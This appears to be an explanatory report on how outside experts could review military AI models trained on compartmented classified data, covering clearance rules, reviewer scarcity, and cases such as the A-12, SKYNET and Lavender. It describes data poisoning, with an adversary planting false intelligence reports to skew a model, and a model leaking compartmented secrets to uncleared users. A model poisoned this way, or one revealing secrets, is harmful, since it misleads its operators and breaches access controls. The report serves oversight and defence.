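# Independent review of military AI models trained on compartmented classified data

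## Why secrecy rules and independent review conflict

When militaries train AI models on secret intelligence, security rules restrict each body of intelligence to a short list of people who need it for their work. Good engineering practice is to have someone who understands a system but did not build it check what went into it. For an AI model, that is mostly training data, the examples from which the model learns its behavior. An independent reviewer would therefore want to read the records that security officers keep from outsiders.

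The problem became a practical one in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks could read secret documents and answer questions about them but did not learn from them, according to *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, The Decoder's summary of that report. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would be kept with the classified data in a building or data center that the government has approved for classified work. The government would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon meant to try the models first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

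Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a risk raised by Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole department shared one model trained on classified data, people without the right clearance could get secrets out of it. Those secrets would probably not reach the public, since the models would stay inside the military.

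### What has become of the plan

The public record since March shows the Pentagon deploying models on classified networks. It does not show the Pentagon training them on classified data.

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, discusses deploying models, which means running finished ones, but not training them. The networks are labeled Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) includes an instruction to "adapt the best commercial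 and open-source technologies for mission use." Adapting a model might mean training it on classified data or hosting it on a different server.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers from 2025 and 2026, which reporters obtained through a lawsuit. The agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas that include intelligence analysis. They also let the companies receive test datasets and briefings on military operations. These terms are compatible with training on classified data, though test datasets are normally used to measure a model, not to change it. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight," which would contain any review terms the parties agreed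 on, but the government blacked it out completely.

The phrase "military-tuned," in circulation since September, does not confirm that the March plan went ahead. It comes from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), an article on the department's change of suppliers, and it has more ordinary explanations. It could refer to separate hosting. ChatGPT Mil, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that the Pentagon released to its staff in August, handles only unclassified work, and a defense official told Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that engineers had built it in an environment separate from the commercial model. Tuning can also mean making a model refuse fewer requests, which a company could do without training it on classified data. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely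 Say No* (2026) reported on a contract document in which the department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI replied that this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording.

One commentary, *Building a Specialized GPT*, describes training on classified data as already under way. Brandon Stackpole, an Army program manager, wrote the undated piece for AFCEA, an association of military communications professionals. He explains the training process in the present tense but names no model, program or result, and the program he runs is for classified connectivity, not for training models. The commentary is a useful description of the method but weak evidence that anyone has used it.

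Congress seems to know little more. US Senator Warren (2026) complained to the defense secretary in July that the department had given neither Congress nor the public "any meaningful details" on testing and safeguards for AI on classified systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the March plan has stalled, is in its unclassified trial, or has gone ahead in secret.

### How a person gets to see a secret

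If the Pentagon trains such a model and wants a machine-learning engineer from outside the project to check the data, the engineer first needs a clearance, an official finding that a person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. Investigators look into the engineer's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and an official then decides whether the engineer is eligible to see, for example, Top Secret material.

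A clearance alone does not give a reviewer access to classified information. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, requires a finding of eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know, which means that the person's duties require the information. An official must decide that the reviewer needs the particular records, and a general wish to check whether the model is sound might not be enough.

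A compartment is a body of secret information with its own access list, and a general clearance is not enough to get on that list. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance cannot see a compartment's files until the officials who run it agree to add the engineer's name. They then brief the engineer on what the compartment protects and how to handle it, and take a further signature. This process is called being "read in." The Pentagon also runs special access programs, which have stricter limits than are normal for their classification level. The 2009 order allows only a few senior officials to create one and requires them to keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

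A training dataset makes this harder, because a useful one would draw on many kinds of intelligence. If it combines records from five compartments, the engineer has to get onto five access lists, each controlled by a separate set of officials who can refuse. The people building the model face the same difficulty, and quite possibly nobody on the project is allowed to read all of the data.

### The case for compartments

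Past leaks suggest that these secrecy rules are more than bureaucratic habit. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables, most of which had nothing to do with Iraq. Manning could reach them because the State Department, under pressure to share more after the 2001 attacks, had put them on a network that the military used widely. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance and posted classified documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general later found that supervisors had known Teixeira was looking at intelligence he had no need to see, and that they had failed to report it fully.

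Manning and Teixeira both leaked classified records after passing the government's vetting. Strictly applying need-to-know would at least have reduced what they could take. A security officer who hears that an outside reviewer wants to read across a dozen sources will think of these cases, with some reason. But both leaks came from broad access that nobody watched closely. One named reviewer reading records in a supervised room poses a much smaller, though not zero, risk.

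Training a model on secrets also threatens the compartments directly. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, described the danger to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. An analyst who works on Iraq has no business reading reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If a single assistant has learned from everything, that analyst can just ask it, and "compartmentalization goes out the window." (How readily trained models give up their training records is a question for the experiments on finished models.)

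The usual solution is to leave secrets out of training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a library of documents that the user may see and gives the relevant ones to an ordinary commercial model, which uses them to write an answer. The Iraq analyst's library contains no files on China, so no question can retrieve them. Raymond's company sells software for such systems, which is a reason for some caution, but the reasoning holds up. The method also makes the reviewer's job far easier, because the model itself holds no secrets. Reviewing secret training data becomes a problem only if the military decides that retrieval is not enough. It might decide that because a model with too little information "can't do its job," as Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German.

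Officials may draw the compartments poorly. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on an October memo in which the department blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission. Some of the records a reviewer cannot see may be secret for no good reason, but the reviewer cannot tell which ones from outside and has to accept the lists as they are.

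### What a reviewer would want to see

The training pipeline is the series of steps from collecting and labeling data to releasing a trained model. For a military model, the main part would be fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Stackpole describes three stages of fine-tuning. Engineers first train a commercial model on unclassified military material so that it learns the vocabulary and the format of a briefing. They then move it to a system with no internet connection and train it on classified data. Finally, cleared analysts correct and rank its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the answers they prefer.

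Each stage of training uses much the same arithmetic. The software shows the model an example, compares the model's output with the desired one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the desired output more likely. After many thousands of these adjustments, no engineer can point to where a given record had its effect, such as one intelligence report among those used to train a model that warns of unusual naval movements. A reviewer would therefore want to examine the training data and each decision about it.

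To judge the risk of data poisoning, the planting of records in training data to change how a model behaves, a reviewer has to know where each report came from and who could have tampered with it on the way. A rival navy that knows which of its radio channels the Americans listen to could send false reports over one of them for a year, hoping the model will learn to treat a real deployment as routine. But the origin of a report is usually what a compartment exists to hide. Removing the source makes a report much easier to share but much less useful for judging this risk.

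Curators decide which reports go into the training data. Stackpole puts a lot of trust in this step, writing that "the curated data means it only knows what we want it to know." That is reassuring only if the curators chose well. If they threw out every report in which an analyst had mistaken fishing boats for warships, the model will have trained on few examples of the mistake it most needs to avoid. A reviewer would also have to see the rejected records, which may outnumber those kept.

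**Labels.** Each training report is labeled with a judgment, such as "routine" or "unusual," that the model learns to reproduce. A reviewer would ask who made the judgments and how often two analysts agreed, and would want to relabel a sample without seeing the original answers. The analysts' rankings in the last stage are also labels. If everyone on the team shares a wrong belief about the rival navy, the model will learn it, and the team will find the model's answers convincing.

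**Training settings** include the version of the starting model, the number of passes over the data and the size of each adjustment. Most are plain numbers that reveal little about intelligence sources, so they are the easiest part of the pipeline to share. A reviewer also needs some assurance that the engineers trained on the dataset the reviewer approved and not on a version altered later, which is harder to provide.

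An overall test score is of little use on its own. The reviewer would want to know whether any test reports also appeared in the training data, which would inflate the score, and how the model did on rare and important cases. The reviewer would also want the results of failed runs, because a team that trains twenty models and reports the best one has partly selected for luck. Ideally, the reviewer would write some of the tests.

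Stackpole adds a safeguard that requires the finished model to find and cite documents supporting each answer. This helps an analyst catch invented claims, but it does little about a warning the model should have given but didn't, since an omission has no citation to check.

US law already touches on several of these steps. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) analyze the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. Section 1513 of the act calls for a security framework that covers data poisoning and insider threats. Section 1533 calls for a standard way of assessing the department's AI models, due in June 2027, with assessments of major systems to follow by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues remark that some of the most powerful systems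 may have few users. A model trained on compartmented data is likely to be one of them, because the compartments limit the number of users.

### The two-person standard

The US military has long barred anyone from handling a nuclear weapon alone. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms has defined this rule as requiring at least two authorized people to be present at all times, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task at hand. A guard who watches the technician but cannot tell a correct step from a sabotaged one does not satisfy the rule.

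The same idea applies to training data. Here a second reviewer means someone other than the person making a change, who must approve the change and be able to detect an error or abuse in it. The reviewer needs *access* to see what they are approving, *competence* to recognize a wrong step, and *independence* to refuse. Access corresponds to the words "authorized" and "present" in the nuclear rule. Independence is not in the rule's wording, but it follows from the rule's purpose, which is to stop one person from acting alone. A second person who always does as the first one says would defeat that purpose.

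Effective review requires access, expertise and independence together. Suppose an adversary has slipped 250 false reports into a training set of 100,000, and a reviewer reads 400 reports drawn at random. If the reviewer recognizes every false report they read, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^400, or about 63 percent. If they recognize only half, the chance falls to about 39 percent. Neither figure applies if the program's own staff pick the 400 reports, because a dishonest staff member would pick clean ones. A reviewer who is not allowed to read reports cannot find any false ones this way, regardless of their expertise or independence.

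Reviewing a training dataset is harder than applying the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Work on a weapon follows a written procedure, so a second person can see a wrong step when it happens. No written procedure describes what a true intelligence report looks like, and a planted one may be faultless when read alone. Competent reviewers are therefore harder to find, and they probably need to know both machine learning and the intelligence in question. They also need to be more independent. Two airmen from the same unit can satisfy the nuclear rule because it guards against one rogue individual. With a training dataset, a whole team may also have talked itself into a mistake, and a close colleague is a poor check on that.

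### Three proposed answers

People who want both secrecy and review have three main proposals. Officials could give cleared auditors from outside the program access to the compartment so that they can inspect the data itself. The program could instead give reviewers summary statistics, meaning counts, averages, distributions or written digests, in place of the records. Or a reviewer's checking software could run on the data in a secure enclave, which would report the results without showing the reviewer any records.

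The word "enclave" has two meanings in this field. In its guide to the June memorandum, the government software reseller Carahsoft lists "classified AI enclaves" among the things agencies are to set up, along with secure computing capacity and a test range. There the term most likely means an accredited facility, or a closed-off network inside one, where guards, locks and access lists keep outsiders away but the people who run the machines can still read what is on them. To engineers, a secure enclave is a processor mode that encrypts data while it is being processed and prevents even the machine's operator from reading it. The March plan, as reported, involves only the first kind.

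## Official figures on who could serve as the second reviewer

Giving a cleared auditor access to a compartment works only if a suitable auditor exists. The United States has millions of people with clearances, but a clearance is only the first requirement. The public figures do not show how many people are on a given program's access list, or how many of those people could judge a training run.

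### Millions of clearances

The most recent readily available official count by clearance level is as of October 1, 2019. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) put the number of people eligible for classified information at 4,243,937. About a third of them, 1,384,060, were eligible at the Top Secret level. About 2.95 million were "in access," meaning that officials had briefed them and they could see classified material. Of those, about 1.25 million were at Top Secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a guide for Congress, still relied on these figures.

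A newer series covers only the Defense Department. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers, read about 5.5 million eligible people off an official chart for early fiscal year 2026, with 2.2 to 2.4 million of them in access. The chart does not separate Top Secret from lower levels. It also includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, according to the notes in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of clearance reform. The chart leaves out four intelligence agencies that the department oversees, including the National Security Agency, so it probably misses many of the people who understand both intelligence and machine learning.

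Even the basic counts are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, checked the figures that seven agencies had reported for the spring of 2024. Of 28 statistics on the number of people with clearances, 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete. Five of the agencies had entered different totals in two fields that ask for the same number. The seven agencies were not a random sample, but together they report on more than 90 percent of cleared people. Errors of this kind hardly affect the question here, because the government would still have several hundred thousand people to choose from if the Top Secret count were wrong by half.

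The more important figure is the number of people in each compartment, which need never be reported. The U.S. Code's *Reports on security clearances* requires the President to give Congress a yearly count of clearance holders at each level, but lets "top secret or higher" be treated as a single level. Officials have been reluctant to publish even far less sensitive numbers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Clearance Data Delayed* (2018) describes how one yearly report stayed unpublished because intelligence agencies could not agree on whether the totals for individual agencies were secret. A program's security officers know how many people are on its access list, but they don't publish the number, and in some cases the program's existence is also secret.

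### Who can judge a training run

A clearance record does not show whether a person could spot a badly labeled dataset. Matching the access list against a list of the department's AI specialists would help identify people who could, but the department does not seem to have a complete list of these specialists.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon "can't fully identify who is part of its AI workforce." The department had described AI work roles and the tasks and skills for each, but it could not look up who held them because it had not finished coding the roles into its personnel databases. It told GAO that it would code the roles by September 2026 and complete the wider job by March 2027. When GAO last updated its page, in September 2025, the department had sent no further news and all three of GAO's recommendations were still open, one of them partly addressed.

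Finishing this work would be of limited help, because the codes describe jobs, and someone whose job is "AI specialist" may spend the week buying software or testing drones. Judging a fine-tuning run is a narrower skill. The department had also not yet developed a qualification program for its AI workforce, so it had no agreed test of who is competent. The size of an access list is secret, and quite possibly nobody has ever worked out how many people on it could judge a training run.

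The pool of possible reviewers may also be shrinking. The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell by 10.7 percent between December 2024 and January 2026, from 778,188 to 695,248, according to auditors' figures that DefenseScoop reported. It is unclear how many AI specialists left.

### A rough estimate

In the absence of real numbers, a simple formula at least shows how quickly the pool narrows:

R = N × q × i

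R is the number of possible reviewers, N is the number of people read in to the program, q is the share of them competent in machine learning, and i is the share who work outside the program's chain of command. The factors N, q and i represent access, competence and independence.

Suppose a program has 400 people read in, 3 percent of them are competent to review the model, and 25 percent of those work outside the chain of command. Three people could then serve as the second reviewer (400 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 3). If the dataset also draws on a second compartment that only a third of them can access, the number falls to one. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an official source.

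An expected value of one is an average over programs of this kind, so some would have two or three qualified reviewers and others none. If each of the 400 people independently has the same small chance of qualifying, the chance that nobody does is about 5 percent when R is 3 and about 37 percent when R is 1. If the same shares of people qualify, the expected number of reviewers falls below one in a program with fewer than about 133 people read in, even with a single compartment. Programs that small are presumably common, because officials must keep access lists short under the rules.

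The formula is calculated as if competence and independence were unrelated, but they are almost certainly related. A machine-learning engineer is usually on the list because they are building the model, so the 12 competent people in the example are less likely than the other 388 to work outside the chain of command. If only a tenth of them do, R falls from 3 to 1.2. Strictly, i should be the share of *competent* people who are independent, which can't be worked out from the overall averages. With 12 competent people and 100 outsiders on the list, anywhere from zero to 12 people could be both. The overlap would be large if the program had deliberately read in testers from another office. Otherwise, the true figure is probably lower than the formula gives.

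Overlap between access lists, by contrast, raises R. If the dataset draws on five compartments and the formula cuts the pool to a third for each one after the first, R falls to 0.04, which is effectively nobody. That figure is too low, because someone already on two lists is more likely than average to be on a third. But the people on many lists tend to be senior officials and their staff, few of whom could assess a training run.

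A headcount of this kind can show that reviewers are scarce, but not that a review would be any good. In the earlier example of planted reports, a single reviewer who recognized every false one had a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Three reviewers who each read a different 400 reports but recognized only one false report in ten would together have about a 26 percent chance. A low R is therefore a good reason to expect trouble, but a high R is only weak evidence that the review would work.

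### Clearing more specialists

The most direct way to raise R is to clear machine-learning specialists from outside the program and read them in. Each specialist raises R by one, whereas adding people without regard to their skills would take about 133 names to do the same, given the shares above. Three such specialists would double R in the example and lengthen the list by less than 1 percent, so the added security risk is small, at least as measured by the length of the list.

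The main drawback is the time a clearance takes, and the official figures on this are easy to misread. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 148 days for Top Secret cases in the first three months of 2026, down from 205 in the previous quarter but still above the target of 75. That average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. It also mixes contractors with a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. An outside auditor would more likely come in as a contractor. For contractors seeking a Top Secret clearance for the first time, ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026 an average of 243 days over all cases, made up of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. Intelligence agencies take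 even longer. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process* gives applicants an estimate of 9 to 12 months.

Eight months is therefore a fair guess for how long a specialist with no clearance would wait to get one, and reading the specialist in to the compartment would take additional time. Long-run trends are somewhat suspect because GAO found that the official times for 2020 to 2024 were too low. The Pentagon's vetting agency had dropped the slowest cases separately at each stage, a mistake it says it has since corrected.

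The specialist also needs a government agency to sponsor the clearance. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government will not request or pay for an investigation until it has offered the person a position that needs one. Someone must therefore create the reviewer's job first. With few exceptions, the person must also be a US citizen, which probably excludes many of the best-qualified people at American AI companies.

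The price per person is harder to determine. Agencies reported spending $300 million on clearance investigations in fiscal year 2023 and more than $983 million in 2024, according to ClearanceJobs, which suspects the agencies changed their accounting. Either way, a few extra investigations would cost very little compared with the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies.

### Faster processing

Faster vetting would bring a reviewer in sooner, but it would add a second one only if a good candidate would otherwise have given up waiting. The government is trying to speed up the process. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official of the vetting agency describing the use of AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The "months to hours" in the headline therefore most likely refers to parts of a check rather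 than a whole clearance, and the 243-day average came out three months later. The backlog is also growing again. The Performance Accountability Council counted about 121,000 open investigations in the spring of 2026, up from 101,000 a quarter earlier, and warned that this could slow cases down.

Officials already have ways to bring in a specialist quickly. They can make a preliminary decision, which takes about 24 days at this level and lets a new hire start work while the investigation continues. That decision does not by itself give access to classified information. But the Congressional Research Service lists a separate rule that allows the head of an intelligence agency to grant temporary access to compartmented information before an investigation is complete. Slow vetting is a nuisance, but it does not fully explain why a program has no outside reviewer.

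### Training people who are already read in

In the example, 100 of the 400 people on the list work outside the chain of command, and 97 of those know too little about machine learning to serve. Training three of those 97 would double R without adding a name to the list or waiting for a clearance. Unlike a specialist from a technology company, many of them already know the intelligence and have a sense of what a suspicious report looks like.

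The length of the training is uncertain, and there seems to be no official figure for its time or cost. An analyst could probably learn the simpler work within a few months, such as measuring how often labelers agree or checking whether test reports also appear in the training data. Recognizing a carefully designed poisoning attack is much harder, and a short course might mostly produce overconfident reviewers. Their overconfidence would be difficult to detect without an official standard of competence.

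### Pooling reviewers across programs

An engineer too close to one program to review it may be independent of another. Two programs like the one in the example would each have 12 competent people, nine of them inside its own chain of command. If each program read in the other's nine, both would go from three possible reviewers to 12. No one would need training, and each access list would grow by about 2 percent.

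Access usually depends on whether the officials who run the second program agree that the visitor needs to know. The clearance itself is not much of an obstacle in most cases. Accepting someone the government has already vetted takes up to two days within the department, according to the Performance Accountability Council. However, ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from the government's continuous monitoring of cleared people can stop a contractor's move to a special access program, with no reliable timeline for resolving it. Moves into the intelligence agencies can also take much longer, since those agencies warn that an existing clearance may not speed things up.

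They would have some grounds to refuse. Two programs that review each other might go easy on each other, particularly if both report to the same general a few levels up. A standing team of reviewers with its own chain of command would largely avoid that problem and would build experience no single program could offer. But each member would know secrets from many programs, so one disloyal member could do more damage than almost anyone on the existing lists.

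## Case histories of secret programs that lacked qualified outside review

The headcounts suggest that many compartmented programs have few people who could act as a second reviewer. Four secret programs whose troubles later became public give some idea of what goes wrong without one: a Navy bomber, a US database of phone records, a program for finding terrorist couriers, and an Israeli system for identifying militants. Only the courier program and the Israeli system used machine learning, and neither was a language model of the kind the Pentagon has discussed training.

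### The A-12 bomber

The A-12 was a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers, and it was a special access program from the start. In January 1988 the US Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop it, with a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion. The companies would have to pay anything above that. The contract called for a first flight in June 1990, but the plane never flew, and the Navy terminated the contract in January 1991. By then the Navy expected the work to cost $7.5 billion, according to GAO.

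Contractors on large Pentagon projects regularly report how the work they have finished compares with the money they have spent. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) gives an insider's account of how the Pentagon used these reports. Wayne Abba was a senior analyst in an office that routinely read them and often found overruns before the military services had noticed or admitted them. Secrecy rules kept the office from doing this for the A-12 aircraft. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Navy sent the plane's reports every quarter to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where Abba worked, but officials there held them under special access rules. Congress had trouble getting figures too. The Congressional Research Service (1989) recorded that lawmakers had required the Pentagon to send them its standard cost reports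 on the plane.

A teaching case from IMA, an association of management accountants, draws on the Navy's later inquiry to describe how someone inside the program predicted the overrun. Debbie D'Angelo, the program's lead cost analyst, joined the access list in August 1988, and by July 1989 she was reporting that the contract would go more than $200 million over its ceiling. The program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, sent lower estimates up the chain of command. D'Angelo had access and competence, but she was not independent, because she worked for Elberfeld and her figures threatened his program.

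Tom Hafer, a budget analyst for the Pentagon's comptroller, was more independent but had much less access. In August 1989 he visited McDonnell Douglas and found that the company had completed less than half the tooling it needed to start production. He sent the program office about six pages of questions. The office cited special access and refused to send written answers, so Hafer had to read them on the premises without taking notes. D'Angelo, who showed him the cost data, had orders not to discuss it, and he took a slight nod from her as agreement. Even so, he worked out that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $500 million. The comptroller withdrew the warning after the Navy secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Betti, disagreed with it.

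In January 1990 another team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics and had to hand their notes to the company for a security review before leaving. One set went missing. The company concluded that the lost notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general questioned any procedure that gives a contractor control over the notes of the officials inspecting it.

Abba's office finally got access on March 26, 1990, because a senior official wanted cost data for a review of four aircraft programs. One analyst looked at the A-12 reports and called the contract a disaster. Gary Christle, who ran the office, compared the figures with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage. Within a day or two he estimated that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling. The inspector general wrote that Christle had also found a delay of at least a year, but the Pentagon's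 research director replied that the analysis had not assessed the schedule.

Christle's warning had little effect. Betti considered him knowledgeable but a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, and relied on assurances from the Navy and the two contractors. On April 26 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was on course. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors admitted they faced an overrun too large to absorb.

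Secrecy explains only part of this. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the ordinary controls could have exposed the problem if officials had operated them properly, and the inspector general agreed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, alongside protective Navy officials, timid bureaucrats and optimistic contractors. Abba also points out that defense programs in general often overran. Secrecy's main effect was probably to delay Christle. With normal access, his office could have seen the figures that alarmed D'Angelo in July 1989, eight months earlier than it did. Betti could then hardly have dismissed him as a newcomer.

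Christle's speed is encouraging for anyone who wants to read in an outside auditor, but an auditor of a military AI model might not work as fast. Christle had reports in a standard format and could compare them with earlier aircraft. By IMA's account, the Pentagon could draw on experience from more than 400 programs going back to 1977. There is no known archive of classified training runs for comparison, so an auditor would probably need much longer than two days to see that something was wrong. The auditor would also need to report to someone who had to respond to the finding, whereas Betti only had to listen to Christle's.

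### The phone-records system

For several years the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included which numbers called each other and when, but not what anyone said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, permitted the collection. Its rules allowed NSA staff to search the records only with phone numbers they reasonably suspected were linked to terrorism.

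In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. An automated "alert list" had been checking the records against numbers that did not meet the standard. According to a later Department of Justice report to the court (2009), the government gave its first written notice on January 15, the NSA shut down the alert list on January 24, and the court ordered a written explanation on January 28. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, ordered a review of the whole system. In February the Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009) reported two more problems.

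Alexander told the court that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture. This is alarming, but it isn't unique to secret systems. Many large commercial systems grow piece by piece until no engineer understands all of them. Compartments inside the NSA may have made the problem worse by keeping engineers from sharing what they knew, but Alexander's statement would be plausible even without them.

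The remedy also suggests that the system could be understood despite its secrecy. According to the NSA's report on the review, released in 2013, the agency assembled a team of technical, legal and operational experts. They diagrammed how data moved through the whole system, examined each component, and checked it against the court's requirements. The team worked under the same secrecy as before; apparently, nobody had previously been assigned this work.

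Complexity is also a poor excuse for the alert list. Some NSA staff had believed that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's restrictions covered only "archived data," meaning records in certain databases, and not the list. The court replied that this reading "strains credulity." emptywheel's *Keith Alexander's Ignorance By Design*, a blog post on the filings, argues that Alexander was blaming the system's architecture for failures to follow the law, and points to three years in which NSA lawyers had given the court incorrect information. This argument is mostly convincing, because a person does not need to understand a whole system to see that a list of unapproved numbers conflicts with a rule that requires approval.

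Secrecy was probably the main reason the mistake lasted. The court was independent and could shut the program down, but it had little technical competence or access to the system, which it knew mainly through the NSA's own descriptions. In an ordinary lawsuit, an opposing side can hire an engineer to test the other side's claims. Here no opposing side took part, and an outside engineer could not have compared the NSA's description with the software.

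To their credit, official channels did bring the problem to light. Government lawyers reported it to a court, which forced a review, though the public could not read the filings until 2013. A classified training run might be harder to correct in the same way. The NSA's team could collectively examine every component, whereas reviewers from separate compartments might not be allowed to combine their findings.

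### The SKYNET classifier

SKYNET was an NSA program for finding couriers who carried messages for terrorist groups. The public knows of the program from slides that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked and The Intercept published in 2015. The agency had call and location records for about 55 million phones in Pakistan. Its engineers wanted software to pick out the few that belonged to couriers, mainly from how their owners traveled and made calls. They used a random forest, a method that builds many simple decision trees and combines their votes into a score. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, there were 80 variables for each phone.

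The NSA's *SKYNET* presentation describes how engineers tested the classifier. They had seven phones that belonged to known couriers. For each one, they trained the classifier to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistanis' phones, then checked whether it could pick out the one they had left out. For the ordinary phones, they used 100,000 drawn at random and assumed that none belonged to a target.

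When the engineers let the classifier miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the ordinary phones. To get more training examples, they searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel. With these examples added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent, according to the NSA slides.

Couriers are so rare that even these low false alarm rates can mean most of the people flagged are not couriers. Popular Science calculated that a rate of 0.18 percent across 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000 people. At 0.008 percent, the figure is 4,400. Suppose that 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers (an invented number) and the classifier found 500 of them. Then about one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier at the higher rate, and about one in ten at the lower rate. Such a list could give analysts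 useful leads to investigate, but it would be a terrible basis for choosing whom to attack.

Outside experts found several weaknesses once they could see the slides. SC Magazine cites one who liked the choice of a random forest but called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the testing inadequate. Another told the magazine that such a small training set could make the results look too good. There were only seven couriers. If the classifier found four of them, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share it would find in general runs from about 18 to 90 percent. That interval is valid only if the seven were typical couriers, but the NSA had already identified them, and the rest may have been more careful.

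ZME Science quotes a harsher criticism, that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the classifier on its training records. This seems only partly fair, because the engineers held out each known courier before testing on that courier. But if the 100,000 ordinary phones in the test were also used for training, the measured false alarm rate would still be too low.

Some of the extra training examples may be mislabeled, because a report that contains the word "courier" might say that someone is not a courier, or might mention a brother's phone. By keeping only numbers with "interesting" travel, the engineers may also have taught the classifier their own idea of how a courier moves. Checking the new examples would require reading a sample of the reports.

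The phone that scored highest belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who traveled to interview militants for his work. The slides labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The engineers took the result as a success, but a journalist who meets insurgents in remote areas can easily move around like a courier. Someone who knew the Pakistani press might have seen this at once, but knowing how random forests work would not have been enough to catch the problem.

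The slides do not show SKYNET choosing anyone for a strike, so the most serious accusation against the program goes well beyond them. That accusation appears in the Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, which summarizes an article that drew on criticism from Patrick Ball, a data scientist who leads a human rights research group. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) describes a companion presentation that lists "analytic triage" as one of the program's three processes, which suggests that analysts looked through the results. The slides also label the findings preliminary. Popular Science thought the slides might date from 2011 or 2012 and noted that nobody outside the NSA knew whether the agency had since improved the method or dropped it.

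SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* recounts a lawsuit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who alleged that the US government was trying to kill him. The judge dismissed the suit after the government argued that the evidence would reveal state secrets. The NSA did not answer SPYSCAPE's questions about whether it still used the program.

The slides also don't show whether a qualified statistician from outside the team had reviewed the work. The NSA employs many mathematicians, and one of them may well have raised every objection that the outside experts did. The episode does show that a competent person could find most of the statistical problems without seeing any phone records, using only the size of the training set and a description of the test. Checking whether the seven couriers were really couriers would have required other information.

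### The Lavender system

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war.

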